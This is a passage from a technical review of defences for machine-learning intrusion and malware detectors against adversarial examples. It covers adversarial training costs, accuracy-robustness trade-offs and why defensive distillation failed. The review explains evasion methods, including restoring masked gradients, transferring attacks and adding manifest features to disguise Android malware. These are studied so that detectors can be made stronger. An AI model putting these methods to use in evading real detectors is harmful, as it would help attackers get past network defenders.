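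Researchers have proposed many remedies, but some lose much of the time that single-step training saves. GradAlign, which penalises gradients that change direction between nearby points, took 5,612 seconds in Pan and Yao's benchmark, compared with 1,996 for plain single-step training and 6,954 for PGD. Others work well in less time. LIET reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2,605 seconds, half a point less than PGD training with averaged weights, which took 7,027. Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out data drops sharply. It reached 50.45% and prevented collapse in every run, but it depends on a more elaborate training loss, since the reset did not work with plain FGSM training.

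Single-step methods that do well on CIFAR-10 can do badly on other datasets. Teymourian and colleagues trained N-FGSM on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and its robust accuracy was 1.9%. Their own method, SORA, reached 35.5% with the same settings it used on the other datasets. SORA varies the step size according to how strongly the loss surface curves, which it estimates from gradients that training already computes. The team searched for better settings for the older methods but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets. They argue that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning. They say PathMNIST is difficult partly because some classes are much more common than others, which is also true of most traffic data. All these experiments used images, so it is still unclear how often single-step training collapses on flow features.

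### Training times for detectors

Nasir and colleagues trained small networks with two hidden layers on 65,865 flows from UNSW-NB15. Ordinary training took 1.2 minutes per epoch and adversarial training took 2.8. Over the full 20 epochs, the totals were 24 and 56 minutes, so adversarial training added about half an hour of computing. Their proposed method, which also penalises the most sensitive layers, took 18% longer than adversarial training.

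This is 2.3 times the undefended time, although their ten-step PGD with clean flows included should take 12 units, probably because the passes through such a small network take up little of the total time. If every unit takes the same time and the remaining work is fixed, the two measurements imply about 9 seconds per unit and 63 seconds per epoch for everything else, such as loading data. This estimate is rough because the networks may also have differed in size. A more efficient program would shorten both runs and bring the ratio closer to 12.

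The half hour of computing gave only modest protection. Accuracy under PGD rose from 8.9% to 28.7%, so the detector still misclassified most altered flows. The training attack was probably too weak, because its ten steps of 0.01 could move a flow at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the budget was 0.3 in either direction. Larger steps would have taken no extra time. The adversarially trained model also did slightly worse against single-step FGSM than against PGD, which should be the stronger attack.

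The detectors of elShehaby and Matrawy trained even faster, in under a minute each. At this scale, the faster variants save little time. Replacing PGD with a single step could save Nasir and colleagues at most the extra 32 minutes, and they would have to guard against a sudden collapse, so ten-step PGD is the safer choice for a detector like theirs.

Searching for good settings can take much more computing time than a single training run. A defender has to choose the ratio of altered to unaltered flows, and also ε, because nobody knows how far real attackers will alter their traffic. Results also vary with the random starting weights. Testing five values of ε and four ratios, with three random starts for each combination, takes 60 runs, or 56 hours at 56 minutes per run. An operator who repeats the search whenever the detector needs retraining spends that time again. Single-step training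 could be useful for discarding poor settings before a final PGD run.

### Retraining only on hard examples

Another way to reduce the work is to train only on adversarial examples that still fool the detector. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, tried this on a detector that looks for false data on a car's CAN bus, the shared line over which the car's control units exchange messages. The detector is an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, and reads ten-second windows of 20 signals such as engine speed and torque.

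In each round, the researchers picked 200 training windows at random and altered them with FGSM or BIM, which is PGD without the random start. They stored an altered window only if the detector's confidence in the correct label was below 0.5. They then drew 200 windows from all those stored so far, added the 200 originals and trained for 30 epochs.

The detector trained on all FGSM examples classified 63.7% of windows correctly under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. Training on only the hard examples raised this to 99.0%. Under BIM, it raised accuracy from 25.3% to 93.2%, compared with 1% without any adversarial training.

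The selection saves little computing, because the defender has to create an example before scoring it. The saving comes from reusing examples for 30 epochs. With 20-step BIM, a round takes about 4,000 units of computing for the attack and 12,000 for training. Attacking the 200 windows again in every epoch would raise the total to 132,000. The undefended LSTM took 57 seconds to train on 1,516 windows for 50 epochs with the same optimiser, and at that speed a round would take about 12 seconds. Dang and colleagues suggest that training is fast enough to update the detector every two minutes, which would leave time for about five rounds after the initial training.

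Their robustness figures need more caution than their times. The test set had only 189 windows, so each one counts for about half a percentage point. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten seconds, so the training set may have contained near-copies of test windows. The researchers also added FGSM and BIM noise to the test windows to disrupt the attacker's changes. This second defence makes the effect of retraining alone hard to judge. It would also require at least one gradient computation per window while the car is running, which adversarial training does not normally require.

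### Working samples cost much more

All these figures are for feature-space attacks. Nasir and colleagues found that adversarial training added about 1.5 milliseconds per flow in each epoch. A defender who wants to train on real, working samples has to alter the program or the traffic, extract the features again and check that the attack still works. Gradients are also less helpful, since the change they indicate may not be possible in the file or the packets.

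The emulator that Ponte and colleagues used for malware took about 8.1 seconds per file. At that rate, checking 10,000 altered malware samples once each would alone take 22.5 hours on one machine. Checking them after each of ten attack steps would take more than nine days, and repeating that for 20 epochs would take about six months. More machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing. Network traffic has a similar problem, since a flow that an attacker has stretched to two minutes takes two minutes to send unless the defender simulates it.

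Defenders can avoid some of this work by using only changes that are known to be harmless and so need no check, such as appending unused bytes to a program. They can also make the working samples once and reuse them, but the samples then become outdated as the detector's weights change. Generating new PGD examples for every batch is practical mainly because they are only lists of numbers, not working samples.

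## What adversarial training does to accuracy on ordinary traffic

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on unmodified inputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, PGD training lowered it from 95.0% to 87.3%. Papers on intrusion detection mostly report a much smaller drop, and some report a gain, though several of those gains come from weak tests or poor baselines. There are good theoretical reasons to expect a drop, but they depend on the data and on how far an attacker can change it.

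### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) constructs a classification problem in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. The problem can be adapted to network traffic with invented numbers. Suppose a detector reads 101 features. One describes the server's replies, which the attacker cannot change, and it indicates the correct class for 95% of flows. The other 100 describe the timing and size of the packets the attacker sends. On a standardised scale, each averages +0.3 for malicious flows and −0.3 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently.

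Each of the 100 weak features alone classifies only 62% of flows correctly. A detector that raises an alarm whenever their average is above zero is right for 99.87% of flows, because averaging 100 independent features cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, so ordinary training will rely mainly on the weak ones.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can subtract 0.6 from every weak feature. Malicious flows then average −0.3 on those features, the same as benign traffic, and the detection rate falls to 0.13%. A detector that uses only the reliable feature still catches 95% of the altered attacks, but its clean accuracy is also 95%, almost five points lower than the first detector's.

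No cleverer detector can escape this. After the change, a malicious flow with a correct reliable feature looks the same as an unaltered benign flow with a misleading one, so the detector has to give both the same answer. Such flows make up 95% of the altered attacks but only 5% of benign traffic. It follows that

detection rate on altered attacks ≤ (0.95 / 0.05) × false-alarm rate.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can catch at most 1.9% of the altered attacks. To catch 95%, it must flag at least 5% of benign flows. Tsipras and co-authors prove the corresponding limit for accuracy. If the reliable feature is right with probability p and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p).

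The result holds only if most of the accuracy comes from features the attacker can change and the budget is large enough to make malicious flows look benign on all of those features. With a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the weak features of an altered attack still average +0.1. The original detector catches 84% of these attacks with 0.13% false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0 to −0.1 raises the detection rate to 97.7% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 2.3%. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, this change lowers clean accuracy by only one point, even though false alarms increase 17-fold.

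### Natural error and boundary error

Hongyang Zhang and co-authors (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that a change within the budget can push across the decision boundary. Robust error is by definition the sum of the two, because an input counts towards it if the model misclassifies any version of that input within the budget, including the original.

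Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} D( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ].

L is the ordinary loss on the unaltered flow, and D measures how much the detector's output changes when the flow is altered. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the defender gives up for stability. D doesn't use the true label, so a detector that gives the same wrong answer for every nearby version of a flow is penalized only by L. Ordinary PGD training has no such weight, although defenders can get a similar effect by changing the mix of altered and unaltered flows.

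The split also helps in reading published results, where a detector's clean accuracy minus its accuracy under attack estimates its boundary error. The estimate is usually too low, because attacks do not find every adversarial example. A low boundary error is not enough to make a detector good, since a detector that flags every flow has a boundary error of zero.

### Separated classes and limited data

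Yang and co-authors (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, objected that real classes may not overlap as they do in the example by Tsipras and co-authors. If every malicious flow is more than 2ε away from every benign one, a flow altered by at most ε is still closer to its own class than to the other. A classifier that assigns each flow to the nearest class would then be both accurate and robust. They measured the distances between classes in standard image datasets and found them well above the usual budgets. They concluded that the accuracy lost in practice comes from the training methods and poor generalisation to new images.

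The condition is weaker for intrusion detection in that a distance of more than ε between the classes is enough, because attackers alter only malicious flows. If the classes differ reliably in features that the attacker cannot change, the perturbation budget for the other features doesn't matter.

Some traffic probably fails even this weaker condition. The multi-class networks that Zhang and colleagues trained misclassified nearly all unaltered infiltration traffic as benign. Infiltration makes up 5.9% of the malicious flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The group's benign-or-malicious networks missed about 4.6% of all malicious flows, and infiltration could account for nearly all of those misses. The 65 features the group used apparently do not separate this traffic from benign flows, though other features might.

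Limited data can cause a loss even when a robust and accurate boundary exists. Schmidt and co-authors (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model that learning to be robust can take many more examples than learning to be accurate. The reason is easy to see in a linear detector, which multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results. An attacker with budget ε can lower the score of a malicious flow by

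ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Suppose a detector trained on a small dataset gives each of 100 useless features an accidental weight of 0.02. On ordinary traffic their contributions mostly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can make all the contributions point the same way and lower the score by 1.0, five times as much. More training data would shrink the accidental weights. Detection of rare attack types is therefore likely to be the hardest to protect, since 87 SQL injection flows, for example, provide little evidence about which features matter.

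### Accuracy and robustness in undefended detectors

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) reported that more accurate detectors were easier to evade, as would be expected if robustness and accuracy always conflicted. They compared three undefended detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from networked household and industrial devices. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest clean accuracy, 99.98%, but fell to 26.8% under an FGSM attack with ε = 0.01 that they computed on one of the neural networks. That network, which they call a CNN although all its layers are fully connected, fell only from 99.1% to 95.5% under the same attack.

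The random forest's result probably reflects the choice of features more than any general rule. Its accuracy was about what it would have been if it had called every flow benign, since benign flows make up 26.9% of the test set. Its 30 inputs included the time of each flow and an identifier for the connection. If the attacks in the dataset ran at different times, the forest could recognise many of them by time, and a very small change to that feature would mislead it. In an experiment on a different dataset, with no identifier among the features, a random forest kept 88% accuracy under FGSM with the same nominal budget.

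The neural networks do not show a consistent pattern either. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than the CNN on unaltered flows, at 99.4%. It was less robust at ε = 0.01 but slightly more robust at ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. Raj and colleagues tested no defence, so their results show how fragile undefended detectors can be, but not how adversarial training affects their accuracy.

### Clean accuracy before and after adversarial training

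An early test of the defence did find a loss. In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on NSL-KDD. It classified 99.61% of unaltered test records correctly. At the largest perturbation sizes they tried, FGSM lowered this to 14.13%, and BIM and PGD each lowered it to 8.85%.

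Debicha and colleagues then added PGD examples to the training data, in shares from 30% to 90%. This made the detector more robust, although strong attacks still reduced its accuracy a lot. Training with larger perturbations helped up to a point. Raising the share of adversarial examples made little difference, except when the perturbation budget in training was 0.7. Accuracy on clean traffic fell slightly in every case, which they attribute to the shift in the decision boundary.

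Three later studies report almost no loss of accuracy, or a gain. Heydari and Nyarko (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection: A Novel Adversarially Trained Neural Network Approach*, trained a small network called ADV_NN on UNSW-NB15. Its training loss weights clean and altered flows equally and adds two penalties, one for differences between the gradients for the two versions of a flow and one for differences in the last hidden layer. The perturbation budget rises gradually to 0.2 during training.

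Nasir and colleagues extended what appears to be the same method with LARAR, which adds a penalty for each hidden layer based on how much an attack changes that layer's output. In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025) trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. They used about 9 million flows from NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a dataset with nine types of attack on networked devices, and added one FGSM version of those flows.

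The table gives accuracy with PGD at ε = 0.10 for Heydari and Nyarko, PGD at ε = 0.3 for Nasir and colleagues, and FGSM at an unstated budget for Gurung and colleagues. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Study and training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heydari and Nyarko, ordinary | 78.6% | 46.8% | 31.8 points |
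| Heydari and Nyarko, ADV_NN | 86.0% | 83.7% | 2.3 points |
| Nasir and colleagues, ordinary | 94.2% | 8.9% | 85.3 points |
| Nasir and colleagues, adversarial | 94.9% | 28.7% | 66.2 points |
| Nasir and colleagues, LARAR | 95.0% | 33.2% | 61.8 points |
| Gurung and colleagues, ordinary | 95.4% | 39.4% | 56.0 points |
| Gurung and colleagues, adversarial | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.7 points |

ADV_NN's clean accuracy is more than seven points higher than that of an ordinary network of the same size, but the ordinary network seems a poor baseline. On the same data, a random forest reached 95.2% and a Transformer, a network that weighs the relations between features, reached 93.0%. The plain network that Nasir and colleagues trained on UNSW-NB15 reached 94.2%. An operator who replaced the random forest with ADV_NN would lose nine points of clean accuracy.

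The two penalties also seem to matter little. With both switched off, Heydari and Nyarko's "baseline" reached 85.35% accuracy on clean flows and 82.25% under PGD. This baseline had presumably also undergone adversarial training, since their plain network scored only 46.5% under the same attack. The best penalty settings added 1.2 points on clean flows and 1.8 points under attack. Part of this small gain may be random variation, because Heydari and Nyarko report two clean accuracies for these settings, 86.55% in their comparison of penalties and 86.04% in their main results.

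Nasir and colleagues report a smaller gain of 0.78 points, or about 128 of the 16,467 test flows. This gain is also harder to interpret. Their undefended network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, while LARAR has layers of 128 and 64 and about a third as many weights, so the comparison mixes the effect of the defence with the effect of network size. In a second table, the two networks have nearly the same recall on clean data, 94.98% and 95.01%.

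Results for the same method can also vary widely between papers. ADV_NN had 86% clean accuracy and 84% under PGD in the original study, while Nasir and colleagues' version had 95% and 29%. They attacked it with a larger nominal budget, which could explain much of the difference in robustness. It cannot explain the nine-point difference in clean accuracy, so the data or the training must also have differed.

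### False alarms hidden by accuracy

None of these studies gives a false-alarm rate, although the base-rate example showed that a very small change in accuracy can mean tens of thousands of extra alarms a day. A change in accuracy combines two kinds of error:

loss of accuracy = benign share × rise in false-alarm rate + malicious share × rise in miss rate.

Benign records make up 53% of the NSL-KDD test set that Debicha and colleagues used. If a "slight" loss of accuracy meant half a percentage point, and all the new errors were false alarms, the false-alarm rate would rise by 0.9 points. On a network with 10 million flows a day, that would add over 90,000 false alarms a day.

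The rates below for Heydari and Nyarko's detectors on unaltered traffic are rough estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the detection rate). The published figures imply that about 64% of the test flows were malicious.

| Detector | Attacks missed | False-alarm rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 19% | 25% |
| ADV_NN | 2% | 35% |
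| Transformer | 8% | 6% |
| Random forest | 4% | 7% |

ADV_NN is more accurate because it catches more attacks, but its false alarm rate is about ten percentage points higher. If one flow in 10,000 were malicious, only about one alarm in 3,600 would be real. The false alarms are partly due to the threshold, which an operator could raise to get fewer of them at the expense of missing more attacks. But ADV_NN also separates the classes less well than the random forest and the Transformer when averaged across thresholds. Its area under the ROC curve (1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing) is 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the other two.

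Accuracy under attack can mislead in the same way. Heydari and Nyarko report that PGD at ε = 0.15 lowered the Transformer's accuracy from 93% to 62% but left its detection rate at 92%. Nearly all the additional errors were benign flows that the attack had altered to look malicious, and the false-alarm rate on these flows was above 90%. An attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to make benign flows look malicious. ADV_NN detected 95% of the altered malicious flows, only three points more than the Transformer. The white-box attack barely affected the Transformer's detection rate, which is odd, and a better attack might well have found more evasions.

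Gurung and colleagues report separate results for each class. On clean data, the original model labelled 98% of benign flows correctly, a false-alarm rate of 2%. A similar table for the retrained model gives 96%, a false-alarm rate of 4%, but this probably applies to altered benign flows, because the class results in that table imply an overall accuracy of about 94.6%, which matches the model's result on altered flows. The retrained model's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic therefore remains unknown.

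In 2022, Zhang and colleagues combined the votes of their three networks, retrained the networks on adversarial examples made with white-box attacks, and added a check for the repeated queries that black-box attackers need. They report that these defences restored detection to nearly 100% against most types of malicious traffic. This result reflects all three defences, not adversarial training alone. A system can also raise its detection rate by flagging more flows, so judging the result requires the false-alarm rate as well. Before any defence, the three networks had a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, judging by their precision and recall. On a network with 10 million flows a day, that is some 60,000 false alarms.

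### Attacks too weak to test the defence

Testing a defence against a weak attack makes the defence look more robust than it is. Training on a weak attack can also keep accuracy on ordinary traffic high, because the altered flows stay close to the originals and hardly move the decision boundary. Both studies on UNSW-NB15 have this problem.

Heydari and Nyarko's PGD attack takes ten steps of 0.01 from the original flow, so it cannot change any feature by more than 0.10. They report 83.70% accuracy for ADV_NN at both ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15 because the two attacks are identical, so the second figure is also a result for ε = 0.10. FGSM uses the full budget, and it lowered accuracy to 80.49% at ε = 0.15. The same PGD step size limited the attack in training, even though the nominal budget rose to 0.2.

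The PGD attack that Nasir and colleagues used takes the same small steps, but starts from a random point within the budget of 0.3. The random start adds noise without favoring the harmful direction. If the gradient's signs stay the same, the average change in that direction is about 0.09 after clipping, while FGSM moves every feature by the full 0.3. This explains why LARAR scored lower under FGSM (31.5%) than under PGD (33.2%). PGD did more damage than FGSM to the undefended network, so comparing the attacks only on that network would not have revealed the problem.

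LARAR's accuracy under attack is 33.2%, well below that of a detector that ignores its input and always gives the more common of the two classes. Such a detector would be useless in practice, but it would be right at least half the time, and no attack could change that. The comparison shows how little protection LARAR retains at this attack budget.

Raj and colleagues used a much stronger attack, with 40 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the whole range of allowed changes several times. PGD lowered their CNN's accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget. At ε = 0.01, accuracy fell to 85.4% under PGD and 95.5% under FGSM; at ε = 0.1, it fell to 28.7% under PGD and 49.5% under FGSM. For an attack with a random start, the number of steps times the step size should be at least 2ε, so that a feature can move from one end of the range to the other. Ten steps of 0.06 would meet this condition at ε =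 0.3.

The layer penalties in LARAR also work differently from their description. Each penalty is a weight multiplied by the relative change that the attack causes in a layer. The weights start at 1.0, and training adjusts them to reduce the total loss. Since the change in a layer is never negative, training can always reduce the loss by lowering the weights, which ended at −19.29 and −19.12. Negative weights reward the network for letting an attack change its layers, which the penalties were meant to discourage.

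Nasir and colleagues interpret the larger negative weight as stronger protection for the more vulnerable layer. The final weights probably have little to do with vulnerability, because their optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update whenever the gradient keeps the same sign. With a learning rate of 0.001 and about 20,600 updates, any such weight would fall from 1.0 to about −19.6. Adding this component raised accuracy under PGD from 28.7% to 30.9%, but the gain can't be due to the mechanism they describe. Both layers became more stable during training, perhaps because another part of the loss penalises changes in the last hidden layer.

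Gurung and colleagues also don't explain which model supplied the gradients for FGSM or how large the changes were. The choice of model matters because FGSM needs the gradient of the loss, and a decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers also used FGSM for both the training examples and the test, so the retrained trees may have learned to recognise one particular kind of shift. Running a search that needs no gradients against the retrained model would be a much better test than the one behind the 94.6% they report.

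### Why some papers find no loss

Small budgets are one reason. In the example with 100 weak features, a budget of 0.2 left the classes partly separated and required a much smaller loss of accuracy than a budget of 0.6. But a numerically small budget can still allow a large change in a particular feature. The two studies on UNSW-NB15 divided each feature by its standard deviation, which a few very large flows can make huge. If the standard deviation of the byte count is 100,000, a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 10,000 bytes. An attacker could then raise a 1,000-byte flow to 11,000 bytes, or lower it to -9,000, which is impossible. A single ε can therefore be too small for some features and unrealistically large for others.

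An easy dataset can also make a loss of accuracy hard to see. Debicha and colleagues split one NSL-KDD file at random, so the training and test records came from the same collection and contained the same kinds of attack. Their undefended model made only about 98 errors on 25,193 test records. A defence could double that number and lower accuracy by just 0.4 points. Testing on later traffic, or on traffic from a different network, would make differences easier to see.

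Weak attacks probably explain more of the pattern in the two UNSW-NB15 studies. Both studies also give unaltered and altered flows equal weight in the loss and increase the perturbation budget gradually, so much of the training uses very small changes. These are reasonable ways to protect clean accuracy, but if the final attack is also too weak, the network can keep relying on the fragile features that made it accurate.

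Adversarial training can also improve accuracy on ordinary traffic. For a linear detector, training against the worst change within a budget ε has the same effect as penalising large weights, because the attacker's gain is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty removes weights learned by chance on useless features, which can improve accuracy on new traffic when the training set is small. Tsipras and co-authors found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images of handwritten digits when the training set was small, but the advantage disappeared with more data.

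A detector trained on few examples of an attack could benefit in the same way, but none of these studies shows that it does. To test this, researchers would need to compare equally well-tuned networks of the same size, repeat the training with several random starts and report detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. The comparison should also include a network trained with random noise or an ordinary penalty on large weights instead of adversarial examples. If that network gained as much clean accuracy, an operator could get the same improvement without K extra gradient computations at every update.

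## Defensive distillation and why its protection failed

Adversarial training needs a lot of computing because the defender has to attack the detector before every update. Defensive distillation involves no attacks and instead retrains a network on its own softened outputs. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that this cut the success rate of an attack on an image classifier from 96% to under 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) then showed that a slightly modified version of the attack succeeded 96% of the time against the defended network. Distillation had disrupted the attack's calculations without making the classifier's decisions much harder to change.

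### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, converts raw scores called logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T to this layer. With logits z₁ to z_N for N classes, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_N/T)).

Ordinary networks use a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose a detector gives a flow a logit of 40 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign". The probability of "malicious" is 0.88 at T = 20, but at T = 1 it differs from 1 by only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

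The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the true labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20.
2. Run this network on the training data at the same temperature and save its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design from scratch, at the same temperature, with the saved probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature of the second network to 1 and deploy it.

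Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. First, softened labels carry extra information. A badly written 7 might be labelled 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", and training on such labels should make a network less likely to become overconfident. Second, they showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to changes in the input. They expected the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

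### The original results

The team tested the defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Their attack used gradients to find the pixels that most influenced the classification and set up to 112 of them to an extreme value (an MNIST image has 784 pixels). They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the share of the 900 attempts on each dataset that succeeded.

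| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.1% |

Clean accuracy changed little. At T = 20 it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10, and no temperature lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Still, the MNIST drop nearly doubled the errors on the 10,000 test images, from 49 to 95.

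Defensive distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, according to Papernot and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of 10,000 test images without distillation and for 7,908 at T = 100.

Nearly all of the apparent protection came from the high temperature. The table already suggests that the softened labels did little. Distillation at T = 1 also trains the second network on the first one's probabilities, yet the attack still succeeded at least 91% of the time. With fixed soft labels on MNIST, which assigned 0.9 to the correct class, it succeeded 86% of the time.

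### Why the gradients vanish

During training, the second network divides its logits by the temperature T before computing probabilities, so it learns logits about T times larger to produce confident answers. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Setting the temperature to 1 after training removes the division but leaves the large logits.

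With two classes, the gradient of the malicious probability p with respect to the features x is

∇ₓp = (1/T) · p(1 − p) · ∇ₓ(z₁ − z₂).

For logits of 40 and 0, the factor in front of the last term is about 0.005 at T = 20 and 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at T = 1. In the 32-bit arithmetic that Papernot and colleagues used, the T = 1 value becomes exactly zero. The numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds p to 1 and gets 0 for 1 − p, even though a 32-bit number can be as small as 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

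The three-feature detector from the introduction shows the effect on an attack. It computes z = −4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 1, and the malicious flow (0.20, 0.30, 0.60) has z = 0.3. If distillation at T = 100 multiplies all the weights and the constant by 100, z becomes 30, the score rounds to 1 and the gradient is zero. FGSM changes each feature according to the sign of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the flow unchanged and the detector raises an alarm.

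But the altered flow (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) that fooled the original detector still fools the new one. Its z is now −60 instead of −0.6, so the detector classifies it as benign with even more confidence. An attacker only has to find this flow another way, such as by dividing z by 100 before computing the gradient.

Changing the temperature does not move the decision boundary, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which one is largest. Any real protection would have to come from training on the softened labels. But Papernot and colleagues themselves noted that perfect training would make the second network behave identically to the first. They thought the second network did better because real training is imperfect.

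### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

Carlini and Wagner worked out why the original attack failed, then modified it. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The new attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. It succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45 pixels on average. They caution that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks.

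Carlini and Wagner's second paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced attacks that search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. These attacks use the difference between logits instead of the probabilities. The difference keeps growing after the probability has rounded to 1, so its gradient remains useful at any temperature. The attacks succeeded every time against distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

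The size of the change needed to fool a network indicates how far distillation moved the decision boundary. On MNIST, distillation raised the average straight-line distance to an adversarial example from 1.76 to 2.2 when the researchers chose the target class at random. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (a correlation of −0.05).

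The researchers concluded that distillation had added almost no value, which is a little too harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60. When they instead limited the largest change to any colour value, that change rose from about 3 to about 6 levels out of 255. The boundary may therefore have moved somewhat, but changes this small are still very hard to see, and every attack still succeeded.

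### Gradient masking and transferred attacks

A defence masks gradients when it deprives an attacker of useful gradients but leaves adversarial examples close to the original inputs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classes defensive distillation as gradient masking. Some purification methods can also hide gradients. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) notes that gradient masking does not defend against attacks that do not use gradients.

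Attacks transferred from another model also avoid the problem. Two networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries, so an input well beyond one network's boundary is often beyond the other's. Carlini and Wagner used an undefended network to create examples that it misclassified with high confidence, then tried them on a distilled network. Nearly all of them fooled the distilled network once the gap between the logits reached about 40. A gap of about 20 was enough between two undefended networks, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

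The missing gradients may therefore not hinder an outsider attacking an intrusion detector. The black-box attack Pointwise, for example, needs to know only whether a flow passed. Distillation might protect better against SimBA, which relies on small changes in the detector's exact score, because many scores would round to 1.

Defensive distillation's resistance to FGSM remains unexplained. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported this resistance, and Carlini and Wagner agreed that the defence still worked when the attacker divided the logits by T, but could not say why. That division would have been enough for the attack to succeed on the toy detector above, but that detector, unlike a deep network, is linear. The protection doesn't seem to extend to all simple attacks. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*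 (2019) reports that TGSM, which is much simpler than the Carlini and Wagner attacks, also gets past defensive distillation. Resistance to FGSM alone is therefore very weak evidence that distillation protects a detector.

### Android malware

Security classifiers gained less from distillation than image classifiers, even before anyone adapted the attack to the defense. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) compared distillation with adversarial training on DREBIN, a set of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious Android apps, each represented by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attacker knew the model and could add up to 20 features to the file that declares an app's permissions and components. Additions to this file do not interfere with the program, so the malware should still work.

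Without a defence, the attack disguised 63% to 69% of the malware that a network with two layers of 200 units had caught. Distillation lowered this to about 40%, and to 38.5% at best. It also made the network miss much more unaltered malware. In one configuration the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 6.4%, which would mean about 3,000 more false alarms on DREBIN's benign apps.

Adversarial training appeared to do worse. In the best case reported, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 67%, and adding more adversarial examples raised it to as much as 79%. But Grosse and colleagues tested a very limited version of the defence. They made 20 to 250 examples once, using the original network, and trained for one more epoch. The six-point drop may also be random variation, because elsewhere they report a 63% success rate against an undefended network with the same design and share of malware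 in training.

The attack was not adaptive, which probably made distillation look more effective than it was. At each step it adds the feature with the largest gradient towards "benign", and it stops if no gradient is positive. Against a distilled network, it could stop because the gradients had rounded to zero, even if adding a few more features would have worked. Some of the fall to 40% may therefore be due to attacks that stopped early. An attack on the logits, or one transferred from the undefended network, would have shown how much of the gain was real.

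### Botnet traffic

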